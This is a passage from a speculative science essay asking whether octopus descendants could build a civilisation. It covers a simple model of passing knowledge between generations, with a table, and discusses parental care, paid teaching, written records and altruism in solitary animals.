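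These hunts weaken the case against expecting friendship and reputation among octopus descendants, since an octopus can evidently adjust its behaviour to what particular kinds of partner contribute. Such descendants might understand fairness as payment for work. They could run successful businesses with strangers, even of other species, and be puzzled that a partner who could no longer contribute should still get a share.

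### Passing on what one has learned

The main objection to an octopus civilisation is that technology depends on knowledge that no individual could work out in one lifetime. Ray Nayler's novel *The Mountain in the Sea* (2022), in which scientists investigate octopuses that use symbols, treats the octopus's short and solitary life as an obstacle to culture. A lineage that had to overcome that obstacle before it could build anything might lose its octopus-like values in doing so.

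A simple calculation shows how much depends on transmission. Suppose each generation discovers k useful techniques and passes on a share f of everything it knows. The next generation starts with fK, where K is the previous total, and adds k of its own. The total stops growing when fK + k = K, which gives

K = k / (1 − f)

The table takes k as 10.

| Share passed on (f) | Techniques known in the long run |
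|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |

If generations transmit no knowledge (f = 0), the thousandth knows no more than the first, however clever its members are. Most of the growth in knowledge comes from the last small improvements in transmission, as f approaches 1.

The more detailed model that Basava and colleagues use leads to a similar conclusion. Animals come to depend on learning from others only if copying is accurate compared with what they can discover alone. To depend on it as heavily as humans do, they also need many others to learn from, who know different amounts. This happens only under a narrow range of conditions. Under most conditions, animals keep learning by trial and error, and in rich habitats they can evolve large brains by doing so. In the model, these animals even do better with a short youth, because they have no store of shared knowledge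 to learn during a longer one. Greater intelligence would therefore not by itself lead octopuses to form societies.

A short life is only part of the obstacle. *The importance of life history and population regulation* presents a model in which simple social learning evolves in short-lived animals too, and cites evidence from fruit flies and bumblebees. In 1992 Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that common octopuses chose a ball of a certain colour after watching a trained octopus attack one of that colour, though other researchers disputed the result. A long life would not be enough either, because the generations also have to overlap and meet. The deep-sea mother spent over four years with her eggs, but her young could learn nothing from her if she died when they hatched.

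They could come to meet in different ways, and each would affect values differently.

Some octopuses lay large eggs that hatch into crawling young, which can settle nearby. If mothers in such a species lived on after their eggs hatched and let the young stay close, they would be teaching their own offspring, related to them by 1/2. Selection could then favour attachment to particular children, and the descendants might have families much like ours. This would give some support to the idea, which Edward O. Wilson raised and doubted, that civilisation requires a mammal-like society.

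If the young still drifted away, the available teachers would be strangers. Teaching an unrelated youngster would not help an old octopus's own kin, so the teacher would need something in return, perhaps food or protection. According to one theory, human novices gain access to experts by offering gifts and deference. A civilisation built this way might have strict rules about apprenticeships but no families. Octopuses sometimes eat each other, so one of its oldest laws would probably have to forbid teachers from eating their pupils.

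The change might be smallest if knowledge passed through objects. At Jervis Bay, octopuses leave the shells of their prey around their dens, and researchers have suggested that the growing shell bed provides building material for later arrivals. An octopus can therefore benefit from the work of animals that died before it hatched. If its descendants scratched pictures on den walls, a solitary young octopus might learn from the pictures how to open an unfamiliar clam. Pictures alone would not teach it much, though, and it would almost certainly need company to learn a language in which it could read about metallurgy or ethics.

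So the objection is strong against a civilisation of octopuses that never meet, but it doesn't show that their descendants would have human values. Paid teaching and written records could provide much of what technology requires, even if no octopus were raised by its mother.

### Concern without loyalty

A tigress hunts alone and has no group to be loyal to, but she looks after her cubs. Adult orangutans also spend most of their time alone, though their mothers cared for them for years. So a solitary adult life does not rule out concern for the welfare of individuals. Octopuses are solitary too, but they lack the long relationship between parent and young from which such concern might grow.

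Darwin's bee-like people would kill a brother for the good of the hive. Solitary people descended from octopuses could be safer company in this respect, because they would have no hive to kill for. They might also find it absurd to ask anyone to die for a nation. But their respect for others might amount to leaving them alone. Someone who would never enter a neighbour's den could feel that it was none of their business even if they heard that the neighbour was trapped inside and starving.

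The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a person who recognises that others are equally real has a reason to help them, even without prior sympathy. If he is right, an octopus-like thinker who knows that its own pain is bad could conclude that a stranger's pain is bad too. On Street's account, it would reach that conclusion only if it already held a value that extended to strangers.

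Both accounts require the thinker to understand that others have experiences. Solitary animals may still develop this understanding, since they need to predict what others will do when they hunt, hide or occasionally meet a cannibal. The male octopus that learned to duck was predicting his neighbour's throw. But a torturer also understands his victim, so this understanding doesn't guarantee concern for others.

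In living octopuses, real concern for others would most likely come from tending eggs, and perhaps next from sharing dens, as striped octopuses do. Neither has led to any well-documented case of an octopus helping another adult in trouble. A researcher could test for such help by confining a neighbour behind a door that the subject can open. Octopuses also open things out of curiosity or to find food, so the result would be evidence of concern only if the subject left the neighbour uneaten and opened the door more often when the neighbour was distressed.
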